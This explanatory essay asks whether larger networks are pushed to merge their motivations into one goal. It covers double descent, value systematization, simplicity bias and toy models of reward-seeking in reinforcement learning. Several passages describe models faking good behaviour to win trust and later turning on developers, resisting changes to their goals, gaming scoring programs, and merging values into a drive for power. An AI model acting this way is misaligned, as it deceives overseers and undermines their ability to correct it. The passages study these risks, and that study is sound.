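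Double descent may not require the larger model to be simpler. According to Chicago Booth Review, Polson and Sokolov explain the effect in simple mathematical models using standard Bayesian principles. They say a complex model is penalized for its flexibility but can still outperform a simpler one if it uses that flexibility well. Their framework does not yet cover deep networks, where researchers see the effect most often. Still, it shows that a more complex model can perform better on new data, whereas Hubinger takes better performance as evidence of simplicity.

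Shah agreed with part of Hubinger's conclusion. He thought that when a model grows and its dataset doesn't, the training process's inductive biases should have more influence. Picking out one network from a larger set of possibilities takes more information, and the data supplies no more than before.

As a rough illustration, suppose the training data determines 30,000 of the bits a network stores. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 10,000 parameters stores 36,000 bits, so the training process has to determine the other 6,000 in some other way. A network with 20,000 parameters stores 72,000 bits, 42,000 of which the data doesn't determine. If the data doubles along with the parameters and is equally informative, the share it doesn't determine stays at one sixth.

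This is the most secure part of the case, and it does not assume double descent. But it shows only that the biases of the training process matter more in a larger network. Size therefore strengthens the pressure to merge if those biases favour one shared goal, but strengthens the pressure to stay fragmented if they favour a collection of shallow habits.

### Smooth functions and short ones

What training favors depends on what "simple" means. John Maxwell, replying to Hubinger, observed that people in machine learning use the word for at least two properties. A function may be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in its input changes its output only a little, or it may have a short description.

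A function's smoothness doesn't determine how short its description is. A square wave that jumps between 0 and 100 every ten steps is far from smooth, but one sentence describes it completely. A random walk that goes up or down by 1 at each step never jumps far, but recording 1,000 steps takes about 1,000 bits. Engineering methods can also change one property without the other. Maxwell gives the examples of penalizing large parameters, which makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and storing parameters at lower precision, which shortens the description without making the function smoother.

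The compression argument is about functions with short descriptions. If gradient descent favours smooth functions, it may find ones that are compressible but don't contain search or a shared goal. Maxwell compared inferring search or a shared goal from compressibility to reasoning that a cat is likely to be a dog because both are mammals. He also suggested that compressing many functions into one general method may be what produces an agent. If a smooth function could be compressed but hasn't been, there is little reason to expect it to apply a general method in a very new situation.

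Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, likewise call simplicity a highly ambiguous term and say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. They argue that this bias counts against the idea that a model would fake good behaviour and later turn on its developers, since that requires a dramatic change of behaviour in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith, whose report they were criticizing, agreed in his reply that people who argue from simplicity are often unclear about which kind they mean.

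Even an ordinary goal can require behaviour that changes sharply with one word. An assistant that aims to do what the user wants has to respond in opposite ways to "delete the file" and "don't delete the file", although the aim itself is short. A bias towards smoothness could favour a looser habit, such as doing whatever worked for similar-looking requests. The strength of this effect depends on how the network represents the two instructions, because inputs that look alike as text may have very different internal representations.

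There are also measures of simplicity that are neither of Maxwell's. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, draws on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. It scores a solution approximately as

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss and λ measures complexity. Lower scores are better. In traditional statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, so larger models pay a larger penalty. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many different parameter settings may carry out the same computation, and a solution that survives small changes to its parameters counts as simple. A larger network can therefore be simpler in this sense, as Hubinger needs. But Murfet's post gives a setting in which the measure also favours programs that correct their own errors as they run. Error correction usually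 makes a program longer, so this kind of simplicity may reward redundancy, which is nearly the opposite of compression.

Under the formula, a simple solution can also beat a more accurate one. Suppose a crude goal has λ = 10 and an average loss of 0.01, and a more faithful one has λ = 30 and no loss. Lower scores win. With 1,000 examples, the crude goal wins with a score of about 79, against 207 for the faithful one. With 100,000 examples, the faithful goal wins with about 345, against 1,115. The scores are equal at about 20,000 examples. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that this kind of bias towards simplicity could lead a model trained on complex human values to adopt a simplistic and dangerous alternative. In the formula, more data reduces that danger as long as the data exposes the difference between the two goals. If both goals have the same loss throughout training, the crude one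 wins no matter how much data is added.

### Loops take up space in a network

Even if training favours short descriptions, search may not have a short description in a network's parameters. A later comment on Hubinger's post points out that an ordinary program can describe one step of a search and repeat it in a loop, whereas a basic feed-forward network uses each parameter only once per output and so needs separate parameters for every repetition. If one step takes 500 bits, a program needs little more than that for ten steps, while the network needs 5,000. Gradient descent also has to build each copy separately.

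Transformers apply the same parameters to every token, but in parallel, so one application can't build on the result of the last. A model that writes out its reasoning is an exception, because it takes each new token as input before producing the next, which lets the same parameters carry out one step after another. So the objection is weaker for current reasoning models than for image classifiers. It also applies only to search, and a shared goal may not need search.

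### Intelligence as compression

Ngo presented his 2024 argument as a reconstruction of the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Ngo wanted to explain why a very intelligent AI might end up trying to fill the universe with "squiggles", tiny patterns that are worthless to humans.

Ngo starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and take advantage of them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. Scientific laws summarize large numbers of observations in the same way. Ngo claims that a highly intelligent system has to compress its knowledge somehow, whether through gradient descent, deliberate reasoning or methods that nobody has invented yet. An AI represents its goals too, so he assumes that the same pressure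 to compress applies to them.

He then suggests that the simplest goals to represent are broad in scope and easy to split into parts. For example, the goal "make as many squiggles as possible in this room" relies on the concept of a room, which has many edge cases, such as whether a balcony counts. Replacing "in this room" with "on this planet" removes most of the difficulty and makes the goal much broader. A goal is easy to split if the AI can score each small region of space separately and add up the results. Freedom and justice can't be scored this way, because no tiny volume of space contains a measurable amount of either.

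Training would normally work against a drift towards such goals, since an AI that acted on them would earn less reward. However, an AI that understood its situation might behave well whatever its goal was, to gain its developers' trust. Because its behaviour would then depend very little on the content of its goal, any pressure towards simplicity could simplify the goal further without reducing reward, and the developers would see no change.

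Ngo himself calls the claims about which goals are simplest vague and speculative. He also says that the argument works equally well for an AI with many goals. Each of an AI's motivations could therefore become simpler without their number falling. To show that the number would fall, the argument would have to include a process that merges them.

### Value systematization

Ngo proposes a process called *value systematization*, which he had defined a year earlier in *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares it to changes in scientific beliefs, such as when physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. He also calls the process "grokking values", because grokking involves a network replacing memorized answers with a simpler general method.

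His clearest example is utilitarianism, the moral theory that one should maximize welfare. People who become utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as everyone else, valuing honesty, kindness and dignity for their own sake. Later they decide that these matter because they tend to increase welfare. Their everyday behaviour may hardly change, but it can change completely in unusual cases. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may start lying whenever a lie would do more good.

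An AI's starting values would be whatever earned reward early in training. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might merge them into a desire for power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might merge them into a goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. Merging is therefore not necessarily bad, but its result is hard to predict from behaviour on familiar tasks.

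The two forces in this account are simplicity and *conservatism*, the tendency to keep existing values. Utilitarianism requires people to accept many conclusions that seem wrong to them, so Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. People also systematize some parts of life much more than others, and rarely feel a need to derive their tastes in food from a single principle. In a network, gradient descent contributes some conservatism by changing parameters a little at a time. Developers may add more, because a model whose core values often shifted would be unreliable.

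Training can also make values narrower. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn as much reward there as valuing resources in general. If that is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. The same preference for simplicity can therefore merge many values into one broad value or narrow a broad one, depending on the training environment.

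Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Ngo's post, asked why an agent would give up values it had. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and W is a handy summary of all three, it can use W for quick calculations and still care about X, Y and Z. An agent that loves two people might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to value the economy in itself. Ruthenis suspected that human values drift towards broader aims because people forget which of their aims were only means. He also noted that the human examples come mostly from people doing moral philosophy, which is very different from gradient descent.

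Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to preserve. A person who values both honesty and kindness has no procedure for cases where they conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. A broader principle can settle such cases, but it changes what the original values meant. Ruthenis answered that people with conflicting rules still choose, after some hesitation. That seems true of many people, and a network can do the same by acting on whichever habit is most active. Merging would help such a network be consistent, but training creates pressure towards consistency only if inconsistency lowers reward.

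### Keeping the details as well

In a follow-up to his 2024 argument, Ngo raised several objections to it. One is that highly compressed knowledge is slow to use. The laws of particle physics imply all of chemistry in principle, but it would be impractical to derive the boiling point of water from them every time you cooked. People and language models store enormous numbers of facts that they could in theory work out, because recalling them is faster. An intelligent mind can therefore have compressed representations without having only those, and it may need more storage in total because it keeps both kinds.

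Ngo accepted this and changed the claim to say that intelligence makes representations more *systematic*, rather than more compressed. In a systematic representation, ideas form a hierarchy in which the simple ones at the top could regenerate the details at the bottom. His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger still remembers the facts, but the theory organizes them, shows which older concepts were approximations, and helps with animals that arrive in the park later. Ngo offers the new claim as an intuition and says he can't justify it rigorously.

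With this change, a systematic network in the 100-task example keeps the 30,000 bits of rules for speed and adds 10,000 bits for the shared goal and its links to each task. A network with 10,000 parameters can't hold the total of 40,000 bits, but one with 20,000 parameters has plenty of room. Spare capacity therefore makes it easier for a network to have a shared goal, whereas in the original argument it removes one of the reasons to have one.

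But the shared goal no longer saves any space, so it must have some other benefit to be worth adding. The most likely benefit is better behaviour in situations that none of the rules cover. Training will reward that only if such situations keep coming up. Otherwise the network can go on using its rules, and the goal adds 10,000 bits without improving its score.

### Shorter descriptions of the same goal

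Goals might also compress less than beliefs. Beliefs have to match reality, so a better theory puts pressure on all of them, while nothing comparable corrects a goal. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt this. First, goals and beliefs are hard to separate, since wanting X is a lot like believing that X would be good. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently, especially if it pursues them hard enough to run into strange cases. It can settle each case arbitrarily and accumulate exceptions, or it can look for a principle, which means systematizing its goals.

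A reader of Ngo's argument objected that a goal's description can get shorter without the goal changing. For example, an AI that has to choose an integer from 1 to 10 might have the goal of choosing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number, its goal becomes "choose an even number", which is shorter, but it will still accept the same five numbers. The reader concluded that Ngo's argument shows a force that shrinks the representation of a goal, but not the goal itself.

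The saving can be large. A list that marks each integer from 1 to 1,000 as acceptable or not takes 1,000 bits, while an AI that already knows 1,000 properties of numbers can specify "even" with 10 bits. The list and the rule agree on every number in that range and differ only on numbers outside it, such as 1,002, which the list doesn't cover. A change of representation therefore affects behaviour only in new situations, and it doesn't by itself turn several goals into one.

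Ngo answered that better concepts can make an old goal impossible to keep. Someone who believes that the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. To keep exactly that goal after learning that the earth is round, they would have to imagine a world with different physics and faked photographs from space, which would be a very complicated thing to want. They are more likely to replace it with a goal that is natural in their new picture of the world, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. Goals can merge in this way if several old ones are replaced by the same new one.

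His critic agreed that different ideas can turn out to be the same on a deeper level, but expected most goals to change little when translated into better concepts. Better concepts also let an agent draw finer distinctions, which makes new complicated goals possible as well as new simple ones. The disagreement is partly about how often goals rest on mistaken concepts. An aim like "help the user" seems less likely to rest on one than "reach the edge of the earth", although terms like "help" have plenty of edge cases.

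Animals seem to show the opposite trend from the one Ngo's argument predicts. Another reader pointed out that a dog's goals look more complex than those of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and a human's look more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao presumably has a more compact understanding of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind may store each idea in less space but hold more ideas. The claim about systematic representations fits these examples better than the original claim, because a mind can have more goals and still organize them under fewer principles. However, the comparison gives no evidence that more intelligent animals do organize their goals this way.

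The objection Ngo found most compelling was that an AI may try to protect its goals. By default, an agent doesn't want its goals to change much, because its future self would then stop pursuing what it cares about now. It might even accept being less intelligent to keep them. This objection doesn't weaken as AIs become more capable, since a more capable AI could be better at preventing changes to its goals.

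Yudkowsky did not base his view on compression. He told Ngo that it wouldn't shock him if the goals of superintelligent AIs were far more complicated than human ones, because gradient descent might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution did. He put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles at about one in four. In *distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo (2026) acknowledges Yudkowsky's disagreement about compression. By then he had spent much of a year working on agents made up of fairly independent parts, which he thinks are less efficient but more robust than centralized ones. If robustness matters enough, a capable system might do better to keep several motivations than to put one in charge.

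### From intelligence to parameter count

Ngo's argument is about intelligence, so even if every step held, it would not by itself show that larger models are under more pressure. Neither he nor his critics argue for a link between intelligence and the number of parameters. Larger models are usually more capable, but a model can also improve without more parameters, through more data, better training methods or more time to reason. If intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns, then the smaller of two models that perform equally well has arguably compressed its knowledge more.

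Ngo's own comparison with humans suggests that greater size weakens the pressure. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are, because human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks. An AI could therefore match human abilities in most areas without prioritizing simplicity as much. The premise about size is debatable, since a brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons and Carlsmith's example model had only a trillion parameters. But the reasoning matches the spare-capacity view that a system with more capacity has less need to simplify.

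Adding parameters could therefore have two opposing effects in Ngo's framework. Greater capability would make a model better at noticing principles that unify its motivations, but greater capacity would reduce its need to adopt them. Comparing a small model with a large one mixes the two effects. Separating them would require models of different sizes with equal capabilities, or models of the same size with different capabilities.

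## The view that the variety of training tasks matters more than size

A third view treats parameter count as secondary and holds that the pressure to merge depends mainly on how many training tasks a mechanism serves and how much of what a network learns on one task carries over to others. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 formula already included the number of environments but not the size of the network. Two works from March 2026 develop the idea further, one for image classifiers and one for motivations.

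### Paying for a rule and for its errors

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a compression problem. They use the same total as Hubinger's sketch of double descent, the bits that describe a rule plus the bits that correct its errors, and write out how it depends on the amount of data:

bits for the rule + (number of examples × average bits of correction per example)

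This is called *two-part compression*. The compressor stores the rule once, but the total length of the corrections grows with the data. An ideal compressor would therefore use a short, inaccurate rule when it has few examples, and switch to a longer, more accurate one once that shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule.

The paper's introductory example is sorting photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water, so the background gives a simple rule, but it fails when a water bird is standing on land. The bird's own features give a more reliable rule that takes longer to describe. If the background is right 75% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.81 bits per photograph. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe would then use fewer bits overall after about 1,230 photographs. If the photographs were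 more varied and the background was right only 60% of the time, it would use fewer bits after about 1,030.

More data doesn't always lead to the rule the designers want, because a still longer rule might predict the training labels better by using quirks of the places where the photographs were taken. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that a network can have too little data to stop using a shortcut, or so much that the quirks become worth learning.

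They tested this on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was below 5, and it had three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. In one setup, the shape always gave the right label and the colour did so 75% of the time. In another, the shape was right only 85% of the time and the colour alone was useless. But the pixel pattern determined how to interpret the colour, so a network that memorized all 100 patterns could get every label right.

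The researchers estimated the length of each rule by adding up the extra prediction errors a new network made while learning it, so a rule learned quickly counted as short. They used these lengths to calculate how much data networks would need before switching from one clue to another, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes to test the predictions. As the data grew, networks switched from colour to shape in the first setup and from shape to the pixel patterns in the second. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicted, because networks used both clues for a while.

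This is good evidence that two-part compression describes what these networks learn. However, a "short" rule here means one that a network learns from few examples, which is different from a rule with a short program. All the networks also had the same small architecture (two hidden layers of 256 units), so the experiment can't show whether a larger network would switch earlier or later.

### More tasks or more examples

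Two-part compression counts the bits needed to describe a motivation plus the bits needed to correct its errors. In the 100-task example, a shared goal takes 10,000 bits to describe and separate rules take 30,000. If both give perfect answers, the goal takes fewer bits in total however much data there is. But suppose the goal is slightly wrong on every task, and correcting its errors takes 0.05 bits per example. The separate rules then take fewer bits in total after 20,000 / 0.05 = 400,000 examples, or 4,000 per task. Extra data on the same tasks therefore weakens the case for an imperfect shared goal.

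Adding tasks favours a shared goal, but only up to a point. With 200 tasks, the goal takes 15,000 bits and the rules take 60,000, so encoding the data with separate rules takes fewer bits in total only after 900,000 examples, or 4,500 per task. This per-task figure never exceeds 5,000, however many tasks there are, because each rule takes only 250 bits more than applying the goal to that task. If a developer added thousands of tasks with 10,000 examples each, separate rules would still take fewer bits in total. Variety favours the shared goal most when adding tasks leaves fewer examples for each. A network could also keep the goal and add corrections for the tasks where the goal does worst, and the gradual switches in the digit experiment make such a mixture plausible.

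The formula has no term for the number of parameters. Size could still matter, because the length of a rule depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, pretraining reduces the data a model needs to adopt complex rules. Like the small updates that larger models need, this effect could favour either the shared goal or the separate rules.

### How a general motive could spread

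*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to study when reinforcement learning would produce a general motive instead of local skills. The general motive is *reward-seeking*, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward, for example by working out what the scoring program will check. A *local skill* is a set of habits that earn reward in one training environment (a kind of task and a way of scoring it) without any reasoning about reward.

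Each attempt at a task uses one approach or the other. If p is the chance that it uses reward-seeking, a is the average reward when it does and b is the average reward when it doesn't, the expected reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those but only 20% of the rest, its overall success rate is 20.4%. The difference between the 60% and 20% success rates, 40 percentage points, is the *skill gap*. Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as this gap is positive.

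Each of the two approaches also has its own learning speed and improves faster the more often the model uses it. Improvements in one environment can carry over to others, and so can the tendency to reason about reward.

With a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill if it starts well ahead and the local skill improves slowly. It can also do so from an equal start if it improves quickly enough. Otherwise, the local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and training stops making reward-seeking more common.

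Adding training environments favors reward-seeking if it transfers between environments better than local skills do. When reward-seeking succeeds in one environment, it then becomes more common in all of them, while the model has to learn each local skill separately. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking passes a chosen level by the end of training.

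### A small numerical case

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why critical diversity rises when reward-seeking starts out rarer. While p is small, each step along the gradient of expected reward lowers 1/p by roughly the skill gap times the learning speed. A rare pattern grows slowly because few attempts show its benefit, and because a given percentage increase adds little to a small number.

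Suppose the learning speed is 1, and the local skill takes 100 steps to close a gap that averages 0.2 over that time. If p is the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, 1/p falls by 100 × 0.2 = 20. If p starts at 1%, 1/p goes from 100 to 80, so reward-seeking ends at only 1.25% of attempts.

Suppose there are several such environments, and the tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. With N environments, 1/p falls by 20N. If reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts, 1/p has to fall from 100 to 10 for it to reach 10%, which takes 5 environments. If it starts at 0.1%, 1/p has to fall from 1,000 to 10, which takes 50. Making the pattern ten times rarer therefore raises the critical diversity tenfold. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship, close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Experiments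 on transformers that learn tasks from their prompts have also found diversity thresholds, although those concern how the models solve tasks rather than what motivates them.

Weaker transfer raises the critical diversity. If only a tenth of each update carries over to each of the other environments, N environments multiply the effect by 1 + 0.1 × (N − 1) instead of N. The critical diversity is then 36 environments for a pattern that starts at 1%, and 486 for one that starts at 0.1%.

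If local skills transfer just as well as reward-seeking, adding environments doesn't change the final level of reward-seeking in this simplified case. The push towards reward-seeking grows, but the skill gap closes faster by the same factor, so reward-seeking still ends at 1.25%. The effect of adding environments therefore depends on how much better reward-seeking transfers than local skills do.

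*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that vary in their starting conditions and in how similar they are. In these simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments increased, provided that it had an advantage on average and did not transfer worse than local skills. This condition is less demanding than the one in the simplified case, possibly because reward-seeking can spread from a few environments where it happens to start out common.

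### Missing costs and doubtful transfer

*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The model puts every attempt in one of two categories, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up the transfer from different environments. It also assumes that either approach can eventually reach perfect performance.

Another assumption is that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help when the model does reason about it. The author calls this "probably pretty unrealistic". A model that has learned to debug code can use that ability whatever its motive. In a more realistic version, skills learned without reasoning about reward would help reward-seeking attempts, but skills learned through reward-seeking wouldn't help the other attempts. The author expects reward-seeking would then win out more easily.

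One reader wanted the model to include how much an AI has to learn for each approach. If reward-seeking works everywhere, it saves the AI from learning many local skills, so it should win out no matter how rare it is at first. But reward-seeking may depend on those same skills in every environment. The AI would then have to learn reward-seeking as well as the skills, and would do better to put that effort into improving the skills.

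The equations in *Physics of RL* don't include description length, so reward-seeking can win even if it takes more bits than the local skills. This mechanism therefore differs from compression pressure, although it can have the same result. It could also operate in a network with plenty of spare capacity, where the saving in storage would be negligible.

Reward-seeking may not transfer between environments as well as the model requires. Another reader, who thought the model captured the basic argument well, explicitly stated the same condition, that updates must carry over between environments in practice. This reader also thought that motives specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to find and learn. What does transfer may not be a motive. Arithmetic is useful in many environments, as a comment on the post points out, but it isn't reward-seeking.

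How much of what a model learns in one training environment transfers to others may depend on how easily it can tell them apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when training switches between objectives, the result depends on how distinguishable the environments are and how much pressure there is for shared circuitry. One possible result is a conditional policy, in which a model behaves differently depending on which environment it recognizes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives an example in which Anthropic researchers produced a model that tried to exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation.

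### Many tasks, few kinds of reward

*The behavioral selection model* is the informal theory that *Physics of RL* turns into equations. In this theory, a pattern of thought gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward. This works against highly specific motives, which are of little use in an environment the model hasn't seen before. If the model already knows what would earn reward there, training strengthens the general motives that lead it to act on that knowledge. This can happen again in each new environment.

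But the theory also allows for an "optimal kludge", a collection of narrow motives that together earn as much reward as a single general one. If developers use only a few kinds of scoring, such as automated tests for code and a reward model for conversation, one motive for each kind would be enough. Ten thousand programming problems add a lot of variety in skills, but if tests score all of them, the motive to pass the tests is sufficient for every problem.

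For motivations, it therefore makes more sense to count kinds of reward than tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks in the earlier example had only four kinds of reward, and one 300-bit motive was enough for each kind. The four motives would take 1,200 bits, while the shared goal would take at least 5,000. Training on many more tasks would not change this unless some of them rewarded something new.

Experiments have not yet settled whether reward-seeking emerges in general. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research used made-up documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user, likes. The researchers did this at different points in reinforcement learning, compared whom the model then tried to please, and found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo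 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. The training of the two sets of models may have differed in variety, but also in length, model size and much else. A direct test of critical diversity would change only the number of environments and hold the other factors fixed.

*Physics of RL* proposes such experiments. Researchers would first train a language model to reason about reward more often, so the effect appears without a very long training run. They would then measure the skill gap and transfer in individual environments, train on groups of environments, and check whether larger groups need a smaller initial boost. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training procedures.

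### Where size could enter

Parameter count does not appear in *Physics of RL*, but it could affect several quantities in the paper. The simplified case shows how much each of these could matter. It starts with a pattern used in 1% of attempts and assumes that a tenth of each update carries over to every other environment and that local skills do not transfer.

| Possible effect of a larger network | Critical diversity |
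|---|---|
| No change | 36 |
| Reward-seeking starts at 2% of attempts | 11 |
| Reward-seeking starts at 0.5% of attempts | 86 |
| Transfer doubles | 19 |
| Transfer halves | 71 |
| Local skills close the gap twice as fast | 81 |
| Both reward-seeking and local skills change twice as fast | 36 |

A larger model may know more about how developers train and score models, which could make it reason about reward more often from the start. But developers usually train a model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and a larger model might imitate the motives in those demonstrations more faithfully. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows why the starting point can matter. In its simplest case, two patterns earn the same reward, and whichever is more common at first pulls further ahead as training continues. An "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern can therefore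 produce identical results throughout training, while the initial mix determines which one dominates. The toy model has only one task, so it does not show how variety would change this.

Greater size could also either help or hinder transfer. A larger network might detect what many environments have in common, which would help a general motive spread across them. It might also be better at telling them apart and have more room for separate habits. Faster learning would matter only if it helped one of these outcomes more than the other.

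Greater capability could also widen or narrow the skill gap. A model that is better at guessing what a scoring program checks benefits more from reasoning about reward. But if it can already do nearly every task well without such reasoning, it has little left to gain, and training would do little to make reward-seeking more common, even with thousands of environments.

Research on reasoning ability, though not on motives, offers some evidence that data can matter more than model size. *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to a language model at different stages of pretraining. On harder problems, choosing pretraining data to suit the task improved the results of reinforcement learning more than increasing the model's size did. This does not show that variety matters, since data can suit a task without being varied. Still, if developers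 train their larger models in more environments, those models could develop more general motives even if size itself had no effect.

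## Do larger networks settle on simpler solutions?

Hubinger's argument from double descent works only if larger networks learn simpler functions than smaller networks that fit the same data. The experiments behind it measured error on new data much more often than simplicity, and they used small image and translation tasks. Later work measured simplicity more directly, but often in networks of only one size.

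### The double descent experiments

Belkin and colleagues worked mainly with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one experiment, the model computed a fixed set of random features of each image and learned only how much weight to give each one. They trained it on 10,000 digits and varied the number of features. Error on new digits first fell, then rose steeply as the number of features approached 10,000. At that point the model could only just fit its training data, and it was useless on new digits. With still more features, error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.

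A neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, followed a similar curve. Its error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, which is the number of training digits multiplied by the ten possible labels. By the same rule, fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, could take a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks were smaller than that, so Belkin and colleagues thought the older theory, in which error falls and then rises with size, described them better.

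One measure of simplicity is the overall size of the learned weights. In an experiment that fitted curves to ten points, the weights had a scaled size of about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. But the fitting procedure was built to choose the smallest weights whenever several sets fitted equally well, and adding features gave it more solutions to choose from. This fits Hubinger's picture of a larger network gaining access to a solution that the smaller one couldn't represent. It doesn't show that the solution has a shorter description, since the smoother curve has a hundred times as many weights.

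Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with widths up to the usual 64 channels in the first layer. Each version made 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In some runs they added *label noise*, replacing up to 20% of the training labels with random ones.

When the network was just about large enough to fit the training data, error on new photographs levelled off with the original labels but rose to a peak with noisy ones. CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and a translation task both produced a peak without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues see added noise as a stand-in for data that is hard for the network to model. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that the version of double descent that appears over the course of training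 occurred only when label noise exceeded a threshold.

Their informal explanation is that a network at the peak has effectively only one way to fit all the training data, and forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its predictions on other images. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels and still works well on other images. On this account, the larger network has learned a good general rule plus a set of memorized exceptions. This predicts better than what the network at the peak has learned, but it isn't obviously shorter to describe.

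### Early stopping and averaging

Engineers often use *early stopping*, ending training when error on a separate set of examples stops improving. Nakkiran and colleagues report that double descent appears without early stopping or other regularization. It often disappears when training stops at the best possible point, but they found at least one exception, in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise.

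When a commenter raised this objection, Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak, but he still thought that bigger models have better inductive biases. That may be true, but double descent is much weaker evidence for it when training stops early, because his inference applies only to networks that fit their training data perfectly. If training stops before that point, the larger network may do better on new data simply because it has learned more from its training data.

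Another commenter asked whether double descent would still occur if one averaged the predictions of many networks that fit the data, instead of relying on the one that training finds. Cheng and Spiegel tested nearly the same thing in 2026. They trained small image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample networks for averaging. Individual networks trained normally showed the usual peak in loss, but the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

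They then replaced every label with a random one. With nothing to learn, the best possible prediction gave each of the ten categories a 10% chance, for a loss of about 2.30. Near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.66 because they were confidently wrong. Averaging their predictions cancelled out that confidence, and the loss stayed at 2.30.

Their loss also fell again as they got wider, even though no rule could have predicted the labels. It fell only because the wider networks were less confident in their mistakes. A second descent can therefore happen without a network finding a simpler rule that explains the data. Wilson does give more direct support for Hubinger's conclusion. He reports that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible while fitting the training data about equally well. He also shows that double descent occurs in linear models, so it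 isn't unique to neural networks.

### What randomly chosen parameters compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for a simplicity bias in another way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They chose a network's parameters at random and looked at what it computed before any training. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so the network's answers to all of them can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings.

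The researchers drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded the string each time. They measured its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated chunks much as file-compression programs do. A string of all zeros has very low complexity, and an irregular one has high complexity.

Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones in the 100 million draws. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability but also roughly doubled the number of functions, so the random networks computed functions of low, medium and high complexity about equally often. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this kind of bias toward simple functions to redundancy, meaning that many different parameter settings compute the same simple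 function.

The bias also affected what networks learned. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random does no better on the test half than guessing. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but not when it was very complex.

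To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex functions. After training, these networks did worse on simple targets.

One of their tests bears directly on spare capacity. They discarded every function above a complexity limit, then gradually raised the limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further made an unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network, because that network rarely chose complicated solutions. This is evidence against the idea that a network will use separate rules just because it has room for them.

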